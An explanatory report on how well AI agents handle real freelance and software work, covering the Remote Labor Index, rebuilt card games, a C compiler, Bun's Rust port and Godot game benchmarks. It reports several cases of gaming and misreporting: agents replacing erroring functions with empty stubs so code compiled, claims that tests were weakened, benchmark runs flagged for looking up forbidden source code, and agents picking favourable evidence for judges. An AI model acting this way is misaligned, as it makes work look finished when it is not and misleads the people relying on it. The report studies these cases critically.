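| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view |

These shares describe the agents of 2025. An agent can catch an empty file by opening it, so that problem should be among the easiest to fix. Poor quality is harder to fix, because the agent has to recognise that its work looks amateurish and be able to improve it.

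The few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, advertisements and interactive charts. Agents could therefore already make some parts of a game to a professional standard, though they failed at nearly everything else in the index.

### Scores since launch

The Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) gives the newest figures, from the index's ranking of 10 November 2026. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of projects.

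| System | Date | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (listed as "Gemini Argon 4") | November 2026 | 17.1% | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
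| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard page gives no confidence intervals. With 240 projects, the margin of error on a score of 41.3% is about six points either way. Chance could easily explain the order of the next four systems after Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2's lead is far too large for that. Training on the ten public projects couldn't explain much of the rise in scores, since those projects account for only about four points.

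All the scores come from the same group of evaluators, so they are easier to compare than the OSWorld 2.0 scores that developers reported for their own models. Still, Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1, and the ranking alone doesn't show whether the difference came from the model, the harness or the budget.

The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months. That matches the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year, but the estimate depends heavily on one model, Fable 5.2. Without it, the best score would be 21.3% and the doubling time about four months. Welingelichte Kringen also points out that the score can't keep doubling, because it is a percentage.

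In the July results, the agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, whereas on OSWorld 2.0 they fell steeply. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the type of work matters more than its length. Current models can finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but in July they still could not playtest a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly.

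### Did the agents have the right software?

Freelancers use specialist programs to make 3D models and games, so an agent without them might fail even if it were otherwise able to do the work. This was a reasonable objection to the launch results. Some agents could only type commands, with added tools for generating images, speech and video. Others had an Ubuntu desktop and a default time limit of one hour. The average attempt cost just $2.34.

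In one early comparison, GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through commands and two when it could also use the graphical interface. This suggests that lack of desktop access wasn't the main obstacle. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models couldn't yet take full advantage of a desktop, though a difference of two projects is weak evidence.

For the July tests, the researchers gave each agent a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work, GIMP for images and Audacity for sound. An agent had up to 24 hours per project and could use a powerful graphics processor. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The researchers also added a second agent to review the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out.

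This answers most of the objection, although the Center for AI Safety doesn't name a game engine among its example programs. It also makes scores harder to compare over time, because the models, software, time limits and budgets all changed between October and July, and the critic was new. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects more than better models. The July scores are easier to compare with each other. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with a similar setup but three times the budget.

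### Work that is nearly good enough

Like binary completion, the automation rate gives no credit for unfinished work, even for a version of Mega Merge that plays well and only needs an artist to replace its ugly graphics. The instructions at launch told agents not to ask questions. Agents also had only one chance to deliver, whereas a real client can send work back with comments.

Mazeika and colleagues address part of this problem with a second measure. Evaluators compare two agents' work on the same project and choose whichever is closer to acceptable, or the better one if both are acceptable. The researchers fit the Bradley–Terry model to these choices and set the human professionals' score at 1,000. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. At launch, Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, so evaluators would prefer Manus's work in about 64% of comparisons between the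 two. The measure can therefore show progress among agents that fail almost every project, but it doesn't show how much work remains on a client's half-finished game.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which gives a better idea of the gap between partial and acceptable work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements on average. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators accepted about a fifth of the same models' projects. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with agents often doing much of a job without delivering something a client would accept. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including Fable 5.2, and none met the standard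 Epoch expects of its employees.

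## Rebuilding software that already exists: two card games, a compiler and a runtime

An agent that rebuilds an existing program has a clearer target than one working on the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators have to decide what a client would accept. It can also sometimes test its work against the original. In the first half of 2026, agents rebuilt two card games, wrote a C compiler and translated a large JavaScript tool into another programming language.

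### Two card games in a terminal

In early 2026, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked for programming tasks too hard for current agents. The researcher picked two popular card games. In Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower, fights monsters by playing cards and collects new cards. In Balatro, the player scores points with poker hands and buys jokers that change how the hands score.

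METR (2026) published the results in March as an unpolished research note, which had less review than the organisation's other posts and may not represent its views. The test had no scoring rubric. The researcher played each game for about two hours and noted what was wrong.

Both games suit a language model because they have exact rules, the player takes turns, most of what the player needs to know is text, and wikis describe them in detail. The researcher also made the task smaller by asking only for a version that runs in a text terminal, without graphics or animation. The agent had to include only one of Slay the Spire's four characters and one of Balatro's fifteen decks, and it could leave out saved games, settings and everything that players unlock over time.

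The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a very simple loop, with internet access and a budget of 60 million tokens. Its context window held only 64,000 tokens, and the harness summarised the conversation whenever the window was three-quarters full. The Slay the Spire run used 26 million tokens and cost about $20. About 98% of those tokens were earlier text that the model reread from the cache, and it wrote only about 192,000 new ones. Balatro used 4.4 million tokens and cost about $6. These figures seem to cover only the second attempt. The first had such an awkward interface that the researcher clarified the specification and started again.

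The fights in the rebuilt Slay the Spire felt very familiar, and the researcher beat the final boss, using some cheats to get there faster. But the map didn't make clear which locations led to which. Many events were missing, and some relics (items with lasting effects) did nothing. An enemy called the Time Eater lacked the ability it is named for. The shop let the player remove two cards from the deck per visit, while the real game allows one.

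The rebuilt Balatro was playable to the end of a normal run. The agent got some intricate rules right, such as the one for a joker that grows stronger each time the player plays two pair, but it got others wrong. A card called Death should turn one playing card into a copy of another, but it copied only the rank. The shop sold two vouchers per stage instead of one, and the player couldn't read the full descriptions of the jokers in one kind of card pack.

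The errors in the shops wouldn't crash either game or look odd to a newcomer, but they matter because the original designers balanced the rules. Removing weak cards makes a deck stronger, so a player who can remove two per visit has an easier game than the designers intended. An agent can reuse all of that balancing work by copying the rules exactly, but it loses some of it if the copy is slightly wrong.

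The specification also had gaps. In the real Balatro, a player who skips a round gets a tag that gives a bonus. The researcher forgot to mention tags, so skipping a round in the agent's game did nothing. The agent could have read about tags online, but it did not go beyond the specification here.

The researcher estimated that they would have needed 2 to 8 weeks to build either game to the same standard. Some colleagues roughly agreed, while others thought it could be done faster. The estimate is a guess about two faulty games, so it is much weaker evidence than METR's time horizons, which draw on many tasks.

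The researcher then asked for both games with all their features. On the first attempt, Slay the Spire had obvious faults in its progression, and Balatro's interface was so broken that the game was unplayable.

On 27 July, METR added that the researcher had re-examined the smaller Slay the Spire and found more problems. Most of them take a long time to appear, or can be noticed only by looking closely or by an experienced player. The researcher's general impression was that models' work often looks good at first and worse the longer one examines it, whereas a first look at a person's work is more informative. If so, even two hours of play is too short to judge a game like this.

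### A compiler tested against GCC

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, from February 2026, describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Opus 4.6 write one for the language C. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors. It can also build programs such as the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

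Carlini ran each agent in an endless loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by writing a file into a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the other agents' changes and deleted the file. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another. New sessions had no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on their progress and on failed approaches.

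Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests rather than the code. He argues that the tests must be nearly perfect, because otherwise an agent will solve the wrong problem. He collected existing test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents frequently broke old features when adding new ones, so he set up automatic checks that new code had to pass.

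This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failures, because each agent could take a different one. The Linux kernel was harder, since compiling it is one huge task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got around this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel didn't work, the fault was in the files compiled by the agents' compiler, and the test program could narrow it down by recompiling some of them with GCC.

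For example, the agents' compiler might compile 64 files in a build and get one of them wrong. Compiling half of the remaining candidates with GCC each time would identify the bad file in six builds. The agents could work on different files, so they could fix different bugs at the same time. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and finding them took a further search. The method requires a compiler that already works, so it would not help someone writing the first compiler for a new language.

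The agents never produced a usable code generator for the 16-bit mode in which an x86 processor starts. Their version generated over 60 KB of code, well above Linux's 32 KB limit, so the compiler uses GCC for that step. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that worked.

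GCC was therefore part of the product as well as the test, so "from scratch" overstates what the agents did. They had no internet access, but Opus 4.6 had almost certainly been trained on the source code of open compilers. Still, it was a large improvement over Opus 4.5, which could write a compiler that passed large test suites but not one that could compile a large real project.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code, which took two weeks of unattended work to produce. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Lattner's verdict that it resembles a "competent textbook implementation" more than an experimental research compiler.

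### Translating Bun into Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs their packages, runs their tests and bundles their files. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program slowly fills the computer's memory, and a program that uses memory after releasing it can crash. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

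*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used agents to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in Rust. He supervised about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once, and merged the Rust version in May after 11 days. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so he has an interest in the project looking like a success.

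The agents worked from the existing code, file by file, and kept the same structure.

1. Sumner talked to Claude for about three hours about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second file.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. None of the new code worked yet.
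3. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A workflow grouped them by package and file and divided them among the 64 agents.
4. The agents got simple commands to run, starting with the one that prints the version number.
5. They worked through the failing tests, first on one machine and then on six combinations of operating system and processor. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

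For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a data channel to a library that would close it a moment later, but Rust freed the channel's memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the fault before the merge.

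Sumner read the agents' output throughout, and when something went wrong he usually changed the workflow instead of the code. Two minutes into the full translation, agents began running version-control commands that interfered with one another's work, so he banned those commands. When he later asked for code that compiled, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Because an expert supplied many of the steps, the port is not an example of an agent turning a request into a finished product by itself.

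The agents had an unusually good test suite. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in. On one Linux system they make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that his team skipped or deleted no tests and that he confirmed they were running. Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* said in May that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's statement doesn't rule this out, because someone can weaken a test without skipping or deleting it. Their claim is hard to assess without knowing which tests were changed and why.

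### Defects after the merge

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 faults introduced by the port, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, an assertion (a statement that something must be true) is an ordinary function, so any code inside it always runs. The Rust assertion that the agents used is removed from the release version, along with everything inside it. One of these assertions contained a step that the development server needed to reload changed pages, so reloading worked in the debugging version but failed in certain cases in the release version.

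Another fault came from a placeholder block size. An agent had set it to 64 instead of 2,048 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. This lowered the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded the limit. The complete test suite had passed with these mistakes in the code.

The port also removed faults. In a test that bundled the same project 2,000 times, the old version ended up using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. Prisma, a company outside Anthropic that runs its customers' programs on Bun, saw a similar improvement. In its test, the old version passed 900 MB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at roughly 118 MB over 4,096 rounds. A set of database connections that used to lock up after a pause also recovered properly.

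Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code, its coding agent, since June. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) searched his copy's files and found the version number 1.4.0, which Bun had not yet released as stable.

That stable release took much longer than the port. On 27 July, Lockwood (2026) noted in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release. Bun's automated account had 2,475 proposed changes waiting, up from 1,277 on 9 July. Piirainen, who builds software on Bun, wrote in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that over 5,000 proposed changes from all accounts were waiting by mid-August, and listed several announced release dates that had passed. Bun (2026) announced version 1.4 on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge.

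The delay is weak evidence that the port went badly, because the team was also adding features. According to Bun, the release fixed over 2,900 issues and passed 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older program Bun aims to be compatible with. The waiting changes suggest that agents were proposing changes faster than the project could accept them, but they aren't necessarily a sign of defects, since many may be fixes for old bugs.

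Critics also doubted the reason for the port. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe", which switches off some of the compiler's memory checks, and about 4% of the new code is inside such blocks. Piirainen argues that the port therefore failed to deliver the promised memory safety. Sumner replies that 78% of the blocks are a single line, typically a call to a C library or a pointer from C++, and that the share of unsafe code will fall. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, blames Bun's problems on the quality of its code, which had alarmed his team for years. Kelley created Zig, so he has a stake in the dispute. But if he is right, some of the improvement could have come from carefully cleaning up the Zig code.

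Nobody has published a reliable count of the defects that the port caused. Sumner's count of 19 dates from six weeks before the stable release. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), an unofficial changelog, lists 36 security fixes in the week of the merge, and Bun fixed 202 issues in version 1.4.1, but these problems could predate the port.

### What each agent could check itself against

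| | Card games | C compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known target | Rules on public wikis | The C language, as GCC compiles it | Bun's own source code |
| Ready-made checks | None | Compiler test suites, comparison with GCC | Almost 1.4 million checks, comparison with the Zig code |
| Human role | Wrote the specification, played the result | Designed the tests and harness | Planned and supervised throughout |
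| Cost | About $20 and $6 | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Faults that remained | Wrong card effects, confusing map | Slow output, missing 16-bit mode | 19 known by July, since fixed |

The projects with better checks produced more dependable software, but they also had far more money and human attention, and the Bun port used a newer model. The comparison therefore can't show how much the checks contributed.

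Two benchmarks come closer to isolating their effect. In both, an agent has to rebuild a command-line program without seeing its source code, though it can read the documentation and run the original on any input. The benchmarks differ mainly in the agent's access to the tests that determine its score. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), it sees none of them. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which METR helped develop, it can run about two-thirds of them as often as it likes, and the rest stay hidden so that it can't just store the right answers.

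Claude Opus 4.7 was the best model on both benchmarks. On ProgramBench, it rebuilt none of the 200 programs perfectly and passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of them. On MirrorCode, it scored 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Across all models, 17 of the 25 MirrorCode programs had at least one perfect run, according to the benchmark's paper, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251 and failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

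Visible tests can't explain the whole gap, because the budgets and the programs also differed. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program on ProgramBench, while one of the largest MirrorCode runs cost $2,600. But the hidden tests may partly explain the low spending on ProgramBench. Yang and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps, and Opus 4.7 made only 93 calls on average. An agent that can see 50 failing tests has evidence that it hasn't finished. Without them, it has to identify the cases that its program might get wrong. METR's agent was in the same position when it left a confusing map in Slay the Spire.

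Rebuilding existing software also gives an agent ways to cheat. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access in a separate experiment, their AI judges flagged 20–36% of the runs by the three stronger models they tried for cheating, mostly for looking up the original source code, which the instructions had forbidden. Both benchmarks therefore cut off the internet in their main tests, and Epoch AI scores the finished program on a separate machine so that the program can't secretly call the original.

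Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the originals are open source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they did show signs of having memorised. This suggests memorisation didn't decide the results, but Epoch AI says it can't rule out some effect. Slay the Spire and Balatro are not open source, so METR's agent probably relied on public descriptions of the rules rather than remembered code.

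### How much rebuilding says about making something new

All of these projects arguably skip the hardest part of making software, which is deciding what the product should do. METR's researcher similarly describes the card-game task as heavier on engineering than on taste, game design or balancing. The original software also gives an agent something to check its work against, which an agent building a new game from a specification lacks. For example, a script can check whether the Rust version of Bun produces the same output as the Zig version, as many times as needed.

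Much commercial software work consists of rebuilding software that already exists. Companies move old programs to new languages, replace systems they can no longer maintain and bring existing games to new devices. According to Willison's summary of Lattner's review, Lattner describes manual rewrites and translation as a large category of engineering effort that AI is starting to automate. Agents can also make such work worthwhile where it wasn't before. Sumner says that without them his team would never have rewritten Bun and would have kept fixing its memory bugs one at a time.

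The reply is convincing about the value of the work, but it doesn't show that most companies could repeat Sumner's result, since few old programs come with a million checks and a supervisor who wrote the original. MirrorCode has a similar limitation. In *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone apparently writing for METR called MirrorCode's tasks less representative than hoped.

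A company without good tests may be able to generate much of what it needs from the working program, though. Yang and colleagues had an agent study each original program and its source code, try many inputs and record the outputs as tests. The agent produced almost 250,000 tests across the 200 programs. In a sample of programs, these tests exercised about as much of the code as the developers' own tests did.

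The same approach could have improved METR's card games. With a copy of Balatro, an agent could have played the same cards with the same jokers in both versions and compared the scores, which would have exposed the faulty Death card. This comparison would be harder with a fast platform game, where the result depends on timing and two versions can differ slightly without either being wrong.

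## Editing and completing games in one engine: three Godot benchmarks

An agent that makes a new game has no original to compare its work with, so someone else has to define a correct result. Three benchmarks from 2026 do this in the Godot engine. GameDevBench has the agent make one change to an existing project and tests it with scripts. GameCraft-Bench has the agent make a whole game, and a model scores recordings of it. SWE-Game bases its tasks on finished games and uses both kinds of scoring.

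Luo and colleagues compared Godot with Unity, Unreal Engine and GameMaker on five practical requirements: text files, the ability to run without a window, an open-source licence, quick installation and built-in support for 2D games. Only Godot met all five. Chi and colleagues add that Godot closely resembles Unity, the most popular engine, and that the online shop Steam gained 1,185 Godot games in 2025, up from 770 the year before.

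The same properties make Godot convenient for agents, so these scores may be higher than the same agents would achieve in other engines.

### GameDevBench: one step of a tutorial

Chi and colleagues released GameDevBench in February 2026 and presented a revised version at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They started from 57 YouTube tutorials and 31 written ones, each with a finished project that anyone can download. OpenAI's Codex split the tutorials into tasks and prepared an unfinished project, an instruction, a reference solution and a test for each task. One task is to add a minimap, and another is to build a walking animation from a sheet of sprites.

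The latest version has 333 tasks, of which 179 are variants of the other 154. A variant might ask for the running animation instead of the walking one. The average solution changes 114 lines in about five files. None of the tasks requires the agent to create art.

The tests are deterministic, so the same project always gets the same result. They run inside Godot and inspect the game directly. To check an animation, for example, a test can read which picture the character shows at each frame, so no model has to judge it. But the tests can demand something the instruction never mentioned. The guide for reviewing tasks gives the example of an instruction to "format" a quest counter, with a test that accepts only "Destroy 5 ships 00/05". In an early sample of 41 tasks, half had minor faults of this sort and 7% had serious ones. Eight people then reviewed every task.

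The best agent, Gemini 3 Pro with extra visual tools, completed 53.8% of the tasks. Averaged over eight models, agents completed 51.4% of the tasks about game rules, 33.0% of those about 2D graphics, and 32.0% of those about menus and other interface elements. Skill at web design doesn't seem to transfer, since Kimi K2.5 scored 91.3% on a benchmark that involves recreating web pages but 18.9% on this one. The tasks are "relatively simple by design", according to the summary for general readers, so 53.8% was a poor best result for agents in the first half of 2026.

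### Does it help an agent to see the game?

Chi and colleagues tested how much the editor screenshots and the instructions for recording video helped. Agents usually wrote a short Python script to split the video into still frames, then looked at the frames.

These pictures can reveal mistakes that cause no error message, such as an animation made from the wrong sprites. The agent can then choose different sprites and look again.

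| Model, in its developer's harness | No extra tools | Screenshots | Video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% | 15.6% | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.8% | – | – | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36.9% | 37.8% | 43.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | – | – | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.4% | 45.4% | 46.9% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.1% | – | – | 53.8% |

The February version of the paper reported that the tools raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 33.3% to 47.7%, a gain of about fourteen points. In the latest version, the same model gains six points. Its score without the tools has also changed, which suggests that the tasks or tests changed too. The paper's main example is now GPT-5.4, which gained eleven points.

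Both examples are among the largest effects. The paper compares having no extra tools with having both in eleven cases, including five in another harness, OpenHands. The score rose in eight and fell slightly in three, and the average gain was 2.5 points. GPT-5.4's cost rose by up to 3.3 times with the tools, so some of its improvement may have come from doing more work. No one tested this by giving the version without the tools the same budget.

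Video alone worked best for all three models tested with each tool separately. This makes sense because the editor doesn't show movement or the view from the game's camera. Adding screenshots to video made the results worse, perhaps because the extra images distracted the agents or used up their context.

The agents without extra tools could also get visual feedback. Their instructions mentioned that they could use images and videos, and they had access to Godot's recording function, but models often ignored or misused it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of making visual feedback easier to get, and the effect of having it at all could be larger.

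### GameCraft-Bench: a whole game from a description

*GameCraft-Bench*, from June 2026, has 140 tasks in 15 families, the largest being platform games, with 19 tasks, and the smallest racing games, with four. In each task, the agent must make a complete small game. One is a dark-fantasy strategy game in which a few specialists fight a larger force on a grid. The player should see a title screen, a briefing, several battlefields and a result screen. The agent has two hours, a library of free art and a screenshot tool.

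Scoring starts with a launch gate, where a game gets zero if it doesn't launch or if the agent hasn't submitted a readable recording of player input.

The verifier then replays up to ten recordings, each in a fresh copy of the game, and the judge sees up to 20 seconds of each. Luo and colleagues let the agents supply the input because otherwise the verifier would have to work out how to play 140 unfamiliar games, and the scores would partly depend on its skill.

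Finally, GPT-5.5 scores frames from the videos against a rubric of up to 24 items, which is hidden from the agent. In the strategy game, one item requires at least three types of unit that behave differently. The game gets full credit only if the differences affect the player's tactics, and at most half if the units differ only in their labels. The verifier takes the best score from any recording for features that need to appear only once, and the average for lasting qualities such as readable text.

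The final score combines mechanics (M), depth of content (D), visual clarity, which the paper calls functional visuals (V), and art (A):

Score = BUILD × (0.15M + 0.35D + 0.15V + 0.35A)

where BUILD is 1 if the game passes the gate and 0 if it doesn't. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best results. Its average category scores were 55.34, 39.48, 42.78 and 36.86, so

0.15 × 55.34 + 0.35 × 39.48 + 0.15 × 42.78 + 0.35 × 36.86
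= 8.30 + 13.82 + 6.42 + 12.90
= 41.44

The published score is 41.46%. The paper doesn't explain the difference of 0.02 points, which is too small to matter. The score is an average of partial credit, so it doesn't mean Opus 4.7 finished 41% of the games.

### Why mechanics scored higher than content and art

Six of the seven models scored higher on mechanics than on content or art. One likely reason is that a mechanic is a small, local problem. Letting the player select and move a unit takes a script or two, and many tutorials explain how. Content takes repeated work, because every new battlefield or type of unit has to fit the existing rules and be tested separately. Two hours may also be too short to make much content.

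Art depends on judging how things look together, and Chi and colleagues found agents weak at much simpler visual choices. Art also seems to be a partly separate skill. Across Kimi K2.6's games, the correlation between art and functional visuals was only 0.11, compared with 0.61 between mechanics and content.

Luo and colleagues counted how many screenshots some of the agents took of their games. Opus 4.7 took about 14 per task and GPT-5.5 about two. Opus scored four points higher on art but only about one point higher in each of the other categories, which fits the idea that checking screenshots mainly improves a game's appearance. But Kimi K2.6 took the most, about 21 per task, and scored much lower than both, so taking screenshots isn't enough by itself to produce a high score.

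The scoring rules probably explain some of the gap. A mechanic that works in one recording can earn full marks, while most art items require every recording to look good. Art must also be fit for publication to earn full credit.

The half-credit limit for features made from plain shapes, by contrast, makes art affect the total by more than its official 35%. In the example rubric, the limit applies to mechanics, content and functional visuals, even if they work perfectly. If every item followed this pattern, a strategy game that worked perfectly but was made of coloured rectangles would score at most 0.5 × (0.15 + 0.35 + 0.15) = 32.5%.

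### Agents choose their own evidence

An agent that submits its own recordings can leave out the parts of the game that don't work. It can also skip most of the game, because the rules allow a recording to start from a named scenario, such as "near_victory", which the agent programs into the game. This rule is practical, since nobody could reach the last battle in 20 seconds. But the judge may give credit for a last battle that an ordinary player could never reach, for example because the second level has no exit.

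The recordings can also make an agent look worse than it is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 2.15%, largely because it often failed to submit a usable recording along with a game that launched. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored zero on five tasks for the same reason. These scores are weak evidence of how good the games were.

GPT-5.5 was both the judge and a contestant. It ranked itself second, so any bias towards its own games wasn't large enough to put it first, but it could still have raised its score. In the comparison with human markers, which used only Kimi K2.6's games, the judge's scores were 5.4 points higher than people's on content and 5.8 higher on art, but 5.9 lower on functional visuals. Content and art make up 70% of the total score. Weighting the categories equally would have reduced the overall gap between the judge and the human markers from 3.3 points to 1.8.

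Luo and colleagues give more weight to content and art because they think a complete game should go beyond a working prototype. Someone who plans to hire an artist might reasonably care more about mechanics. The last column below uses a weight of 0.25 for every category.

| Model | Mechanics | Content | Visuals | Art | Published score | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3 | 39.5 | 42.8 | 36.9 | 41.5 | 43.6 |
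| GPT-5.5 | 54.4 | 38.6 | 41.8 | 32.9 | 39.5 | 41.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8 | 28.1 | 33.7 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 32.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 32.3 | 22.6 | 27.5 | 20.7 | 24.1 | 25.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.2 | 17.8 | 21.1 | 14.6 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 14.9 | 8.9 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Equal weights would raise most scores by one or two points, but no set of weights could change the ranking, because the models finish in the same order in every category.

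The mix of games could matter more, since a benchmark with many more puzzles might have had a different winner. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in six of the 15 families, including puzzles (46.8% against 35.9%), while Opus led on horror games (57.3% against 49.1%).

### SWE-Game: finished games as the standard

In September, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) based every task in *SWE-Game* on a finished Godot game. They made or adapted 41 reference implementations, 24 in 2D and 17 in 3D, with a median of about 3,400 lines of code. In one of them, Beacon Relay, the player carries unstable energy cells across floating islands and has to deliver each one before its fuse runs out.

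The 41 games produce 247 tasks of five types.

- From a brief: the agent gets a short description, art and a video of the reference game. It writes its own design document and then the game.
- From a design document: the agent gets the full rules, controls and content, with the same art and video.
- From a skeleton: the agent gets a project with placeholder levels and a list of required behaviours.
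- Repair: the agent gets a game with a bug and a player's description of the symptoms, which doesn't say where the fault is. There are 83 of these tasks.
- Porting: the agent gets the complete Godot source code and has to recreate the game in Unity.

The agent's game may have a completely different structure from the reference, so the agent labels its objects to help the evaluator find them, marking which one is the player, which are hazards and which variable holds the player's health. The evaluator's scripts can then move the player into spikes and check that the player loses health or dies. This check can detect harmless spikes, which can look exactly like dangerous ones on video.

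Agents also submit recordings of their features, as in GameCraft-Bench, but as a control, Chen and colleagues run the game for the same length of time without pressing anything. If the same result appears, for example because the victory screen comes up by itself, the recording earns no credit for it.

The paper covers six models, and none of them is GPT-6 Astra or one of Anthropic's Fable models. The scores are out of 100.

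| Model | Brief | Design document | Skeleton | Repair | Port to Unity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.4 | 59.7 | 54.1 | 83.5 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.2 | 52.7 | 43.1 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 39.0 | 48.6 | 40.8 | 52.4 | 59.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.5 | 42.6 | 35.7 | 27.4 | 49.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 31.1 | 40.2 | 34.4 | 27.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 27.0 | 37.4 | 39.2 | 26.1 | 51.2 |

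Each column has its own scoring formula, so differences between columns are only a rough guide to difficulty. Still, every model did better with a design document than with a brief. GPT-5.6 Luna gained over 18 points, even though it scored highest for writing design documents (92.7, compared with 53.9 for Opus 5). It seems to have had trouble carrying out the plan. Missing requirements made up 56% of the faults that Chen and colleagues categorised in its games. Opus 5 also made about twice as many tool calls when working from a brief, so it may just have worked for longer.

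Five of the six models did worse with a skeleton than with a design document, even though the skeleton gives them some code to start from. The skeleton's levels are empty, and the agent doesn't get the full design. Opus 5's content score fell from 61.1 with the design document to 36.9 with the skeleton, while its scores for mechanics, playability and visuals all rose. Knowing what to put in the game seems to have helped more than having a project already set up.

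Scores differed most on repair, where Opus 5 scored 83.5 and the three weakest models scored 26 to 28. The repair score multiplies four factors, including whether the bug is gone and whether the other tested behaviours still work, so a fix that breaks half of those behaviours loses half its credit.

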